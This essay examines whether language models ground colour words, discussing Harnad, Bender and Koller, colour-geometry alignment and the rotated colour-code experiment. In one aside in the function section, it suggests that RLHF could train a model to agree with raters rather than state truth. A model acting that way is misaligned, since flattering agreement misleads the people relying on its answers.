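In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, rather than only to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese words and never to a thing in the world.

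Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of words in the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the sense organs, and categorical representations keep only part of that information. Once these have grounded the basic words, speakers can combine them to express the rest, so someone who knows "dark" and "green" can understand "dark green" without being taught it separately.

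By Harnad's standard, matching human colour geometry does not ground a text-only model's colour words. The model may place "red" exactly where people do relative to "orange" and "green", but, like a dictionary, it relates words only to other words. A vision encoder has something like Harnad's sensory representations but no words. A vision-language model comes closest to the combination of the two that he proposed.

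Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers want to get across. A model trained only on form, the observable marks or sounds of a language, never encounters those intents. They conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

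Bender and Koller's main illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages that two stranded English speakers exchange. It may notice that certain words occur in similar contexts, but it has never observed the objects, so it could not pick out the one that a word refers to from a set of alternatives. This tests whether the octopus can apply words to things, and an octopus with a perfect geometry of colour words would still fail if asked to match those words to painted chips. Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture similarity between words, but call this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning".

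Bender and Koller grant that a learner could get partial grounding in what programs do from code on the web if it were equipped to recognise unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Colour codes play a similar role in web text, where "red" often appears near #FF0000. The comparison is imperfect because a code is itself a string of characters and becomes a colour only when a screen displays it, but a model trained on web pages still has more information to learn from than the octopus.

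### How structure could fix reference

One reply to the octopus argument accepts that the octopus has access only to text. If colour words are arranged in the same way as the colours themselves, one can align the two arrangements and work out which word belongs to which colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière report evidence for the general idea from Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They found that linear mappings could connect the two kinds of embedding space, and that larger models had more similar geometries.

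Fitting such a mapping normally takes some known pairs of words and images, and these pairs supply part of what Bender and Koller say is missing. The reply is strongest if no pairs are needed. For colour, this depends on symmetry:

1. Take the human colours, keep all the distances between them, and remove the names.
2. Suppose that some rotation or reflection moves the whole arrangement onto itself, with green landing where red was. Every distance is the same as before.
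3. Red and green then have the same pattern of distances to the rest, so no table of distances could settle which of them is red.
4. Now suppose instead that every rearrangement of the colours changes some distance. Only one pairing then makes all the distances agree.
5. A model that reproduces the distances therefore has exactly one position that fits red, and a computer can find it without a single labelled sample.

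Real models match only approximately, so the asymmetries have to be larger than the errors. Let D be the list of reference distances, D′ the model's distances for the same pairs, and Dπ the reference distances after a wrong pairing π has rearranged the colours. The correct pairing is sure to fit better than π if

‖D′ − D‖ < ½ ‖D − Dπ‖.

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The three screen primaries show how uneven this protection can be. In CIELAB, the straight-line distance is 171 from red to green, 176 from red to blue and 259 from green to blue. Exchanging green and blue swaps the 171 with the 176, so the right-hand side is ½√(5² + 5²) ≈ 3.5. Exchanging red and green swaps the 176 with the 259, which gives ½√(83² + 83²) ≈ 59. A model would have to be very accurate to guarantee that its green can't be mistaken for blue, but it could make large errors before its green could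 be mistaken for red.

The reference must also be right. Under CIEDE2000, the same three distances are 87, 53 and 83. If a model that reproduced the CIELAB distances perfectly were aligned with CIEDE2000, the best fit would pair the distances in order of length, which would match the model's red with blue, its green with red and its blue with green. Three colours are an extreme case, since each further colour adds distances that a wrong pairing would have to match, but an error in the reference can make a wrong mapping look reliable.

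GPT-4's ratings passed this test for most of the 93 colours. The embeddings of text-only models have not shown nearly enough detail to pass, since they match colour space mostly in how colours cluster. The reply to Bender and Koller is therefore sound in principle, but results from text-only models, to which it should apply, do not yet support it.

Even a successful alignment might not settle the dispute, because it relies on a table of distances between actual colours, which the language model lacks. Bender and Koller could say that the researcher made the connection. They also imagine a system trained on text and photographs without any indication of which go together, and hold that it could not answer questions about a picture. This claim is easier to challenge, because the system could connect its colour words to its image colours by itself if both formed the same lopsided shape. Researchers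 could test this by aligning a text-only model's colour words with an image-only encoder's colour patches without using any pairs. None of the colour studies described here has done so.

A learner with an accurate three-dimensional layout of colour words would need only four labelled samples to work out the rest, provided the four colours don't lie in one plane. The distance from one known colour places an unknown colour somewhere on a sphere. A second distance narrows this to a circle, a third to two mirror-image points, and a fourth to a single point.

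### Colour codes in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave language models many more samples than that. They tested text-only models, namely four versions of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion). The prompt listed RGB codes with their names, such as (255, 0, 0) and "red", and ended with a new code for the model to name.

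The names came from a set of 367. In the harder test, each prompt contained 63 pairs: three primary colours, three secondary colours, and 57 others from one region of RGB space. The model then had to name colours outside that region, for example navy blue after a prompt full of reds. In the easier test, the prompt had 70 pairs, most of them sampled at random from all the colours.

GPT-3could have memorised tables of colour codes, which are common on the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore built rotated worlds, in which they rotated all the codes by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around a fixed axis of RGB space but kept the colour names the same. One quarter turn changes (r, g, b) to (r, 255 − b, g). Red becomes (255, 255, 0), normally the code for yellow, and blue becomes (0, 0, 0), normally black. The distance between "red" and "blue" is still 361, so a model that relies on the relations between colours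 should do as well as before, while one that relies on memorised codes should fail. As a control, they also assigned the names to codes at random, which destroys the relations too.

| GPT-3's correct answers | True codes | Rotated codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New region, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| New region, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Random sample, first answer | 42% | 41% | 14% |
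| Random sample, any of three answers | 63% | 62% | 12% |
| New region, first answer, whole name required | 19% | 20% | 8% |

According to the article's main text, GPT-3 scored more than 40% on the harder test, but in the tables that figure appears only for the random sample. The GPT-2 models got no more than 11% of first answers right in the new region. GPT-3's mistakes were often reasonable, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, the colours it named were 96 RGB units from the correct ones, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random.

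Rotating the colour codes made almost no difference. Patel and Pavlick infer that GPT-3 used the structure it had learned from text, and that this structure might be nearly the same as what a learner with access to the world would acquire. *Representation in large language models* likewise argues that a model with only a look-up table could not have generalised to the rotated codes.

A much simpler method would produce the same pattern of scores as GPT-3. Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the correct name, so "green" counted as correct for dark green, and every prompt included the six primary and secondary colours. A program could therefore copy the name of the example nearest to the new colour code and often be right. Rotation preserves the distances between codes, so the program would score equally well with rotated codes and worse with random ones, even though it would contain no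 information about colour words. Patel and Pavlick compared GPT-3 with random guessing but not with a program of this kind.

The scores for whole names are better evidence, because copying cannot produce a name that the prompt doesn't contain. GPT-3 still got 19% right with true codes and 20% with rotated ones. It might have assembled some of these names from parts, for example by taking "dark" from "dark red" and adding "blue". Its 8% score with random codes is stranger, because nothing in those prompts reveals which name belongs to an unseen code, and guessing among the roughly 300 remaining names would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Patel and Pavlick do not explain the excess, and whatever caused it may have raised the other scores too.

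They ran similar tests with directions, which bear on Harnad's idea that other words can be grounded by combining words that are already grounded. The prompts showed grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. When the examples covered only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 named northeast and the other combinations correctly 12% of the time, slightly below the 13% expected from guessing among the directions. It did better on new combinations when the prompt included examples of other combinations.

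The colour experiment is thus an early and rather rough test of application, using codes instead of visible samples. Its results make plain memorisation unlikely, but don't establish that the geometry of colour words explains them. No one appears to have repeated the rotated test with a newer model. A new study should include the nearest-example program and hold out names that share no word with the prompt, such as "violet" or "teal".

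### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that much of this debate confuses different senses of the word "grounding". They distinguish five:

| Kind | What it connects a colour word to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The colour itself |
| Sensorimotor | A sensory representation, such as a stored impression of red |
| Relational | Other words, such as "orange" and "crimson" |
| Communicative | A shared understanding between speakers |
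| Epistemic | Stored facts, such as an entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how any representation comes to be about the world. This counts against Harnad's own solution, and it also means that adding images does not automatically help. A vision-language model links words to image embeddings, but something still has to make the image embeddings stand for colours.

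A recovered colour geometry is relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a structural match is enough for reference, because such matches are too easy to find. One could hang 18 lamps in a room so that the distances between them matched those between 18 colour words. The words would fit the lamps as well as they fit the colours, but "red" would not refer to a lamp. The symmetry argument does not answer this objection, because it assumes that the words are about colours and only establishes which word goes with which colour.

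In their view, the geometry lacks the right kind of causes and history. The words must carry information about colours because colours helped produce them. The model must also have acquired the function of representing colours correctly, since otherwise nothing would count as misrepresenting them.

Text can meet the causal condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who has handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in such a chain. Sighted writers see red things and write about them, and the model learns from what they wrote.

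The condition about function is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better candidate in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. If raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of stating facts, and it misrepresents the world when it calls a ripe tomato blue. This step is open to doubt, because raters reward what they believe to be true, so the same training would equally well give the model the function of agreeing with raters.

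They also suggest that a prompt with examples can briefly give a model such a function. They cite the colour-code experiment, although they describe it the other way round, as a test in which the model produced codes for names. The rotated worlds make this an awkward example, because GPT-3 did just as well when the correct answers were false of real colours, so the standard of success came from the list in the prompt rather than from the colours themselves.

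On this account, the degree of match matters less than it does in the symmetry argument. A chatbot with the right history could refer to red even if its colour geometry were crude, while a model with a perfect geometry could fail to. The account thus separates referring to a colour from applying its name correctly. Someone who confuses elms with beeches can still talk about elms, but can't reliably point one out. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that grounded representations would not by themselves amount to understanding.

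### People who cannot see the colours

People who lack some or all colour vision provide a natural test of what can be learned about colour from testimony. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants had the normal structure for colour names but could not apply all of it to the colours themselves. A good score on colour words is therefore weak evidence of how someone would sort colour chips, and the same caution applies to a model tested only on words.

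The totally blind participants, who had learned only part of the structure, better show what language can teach without sight. Liu and colleagues did find the usual colour associations in many people blind from birth, so testimony seems to convey what a colour is associated with better than how similar it is to other colours. The results for text-only models are similar, since their embeddings also contain rough groupings of colours but few of the finer distances.

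The resemblance has limits, because blind people learn colour words under conditions that no text-only model shares. They have touched snow, so a sentence about white snow connects a colour word to something they have experienced. They can also ask questions. Bender and Koller stress that children learn words by attending to things together with another person, and cite evidence that toddlers learn a label from someone who shares their attention but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Blind people's knowledge of colour therefore shows that some of the structure can be learned without sight, but not that it can be learned from text alone.

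A blind person with a device that reads out colour codes could go further. Once they had learned which codes go with which names, they could sort shirts by colour and tell a ripe tomato from a green one. They would be applying colour words without experiencing colour. A text-only model that receives hex codes is in a similar position. A camera and a short program would give the model samples from the world, so its lack of eyes doesn't permanently prevent it from applying colour words. It would remain an open question whether the device's user, or the model, knew what red looks like.

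### Structure and experience

Philosophers since John Locke have asked a version of this question about humans, namely whether two people could use colour words in exactly the same way even if grass gave one of them the experience that blood gives the other. Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, sets out the usual objection, that colour space is asymmetric. An undetectable inversion would require experiences that differ in quality but have the same structure, and exchanging red and green in an asymmetric space would change the structure.

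MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, points out that the purest red, green, yellow and blue differ in lightness. Because of this asymmetry, a person whose yellow and blue were swapped would choose different chips on the Munsell chart as the best examples of those colours, and a researcher could detect the swap. This is also why a test of colour geometry should include lightness.

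The psychologist Stephen Palmer used constraints of this kind to defend functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) objects that Palmer's constraints still allow many rearrangements of the colours, and that the constraints are accidents of how human vision works. The second objection is serious for a theory of what experience is, but it hardly matters for the question of which word goes with which colour, since the words in a model's training text came from people with that visual system. The first objection matters for both questions, because a model could match the structure under any of the remaining rearrangements and still have its colours mixed up.

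Relations beyond colour space could rule some of them out. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that the nature of colour experience depends on these relations as well as on relations between colours. Even if red and green were perfectly symmetrical, people would still associate only one of them with blood and fire. Text contains many such associations, which a language model could use to identify red, along with its distance from other colours.

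None of this establishes what colour experiences are like. *The scrambling theorem* (2006) offers a proof that inversions, and in fact any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences, are logically possible whether or not colour space is symmetrical. If so, two people could make the same similarity judgements about every pair of chips and give every chip the same name, yet have different experiences throughout. Their similarity matrices would be identical, including any asymmetries in the colour space. The paper concludes that experiences are not the same thing as functional relations, though the two might still occur together in the actual world.

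If so, the symmetry argument can establish which position in a model's layout corresponds to red, but not whether the model experiences red. A model with a matching rate of 100% might have no colour experience. Nor would a poor match show that a model had none, since colour-blind people match typical viewers poorly but still see colours.
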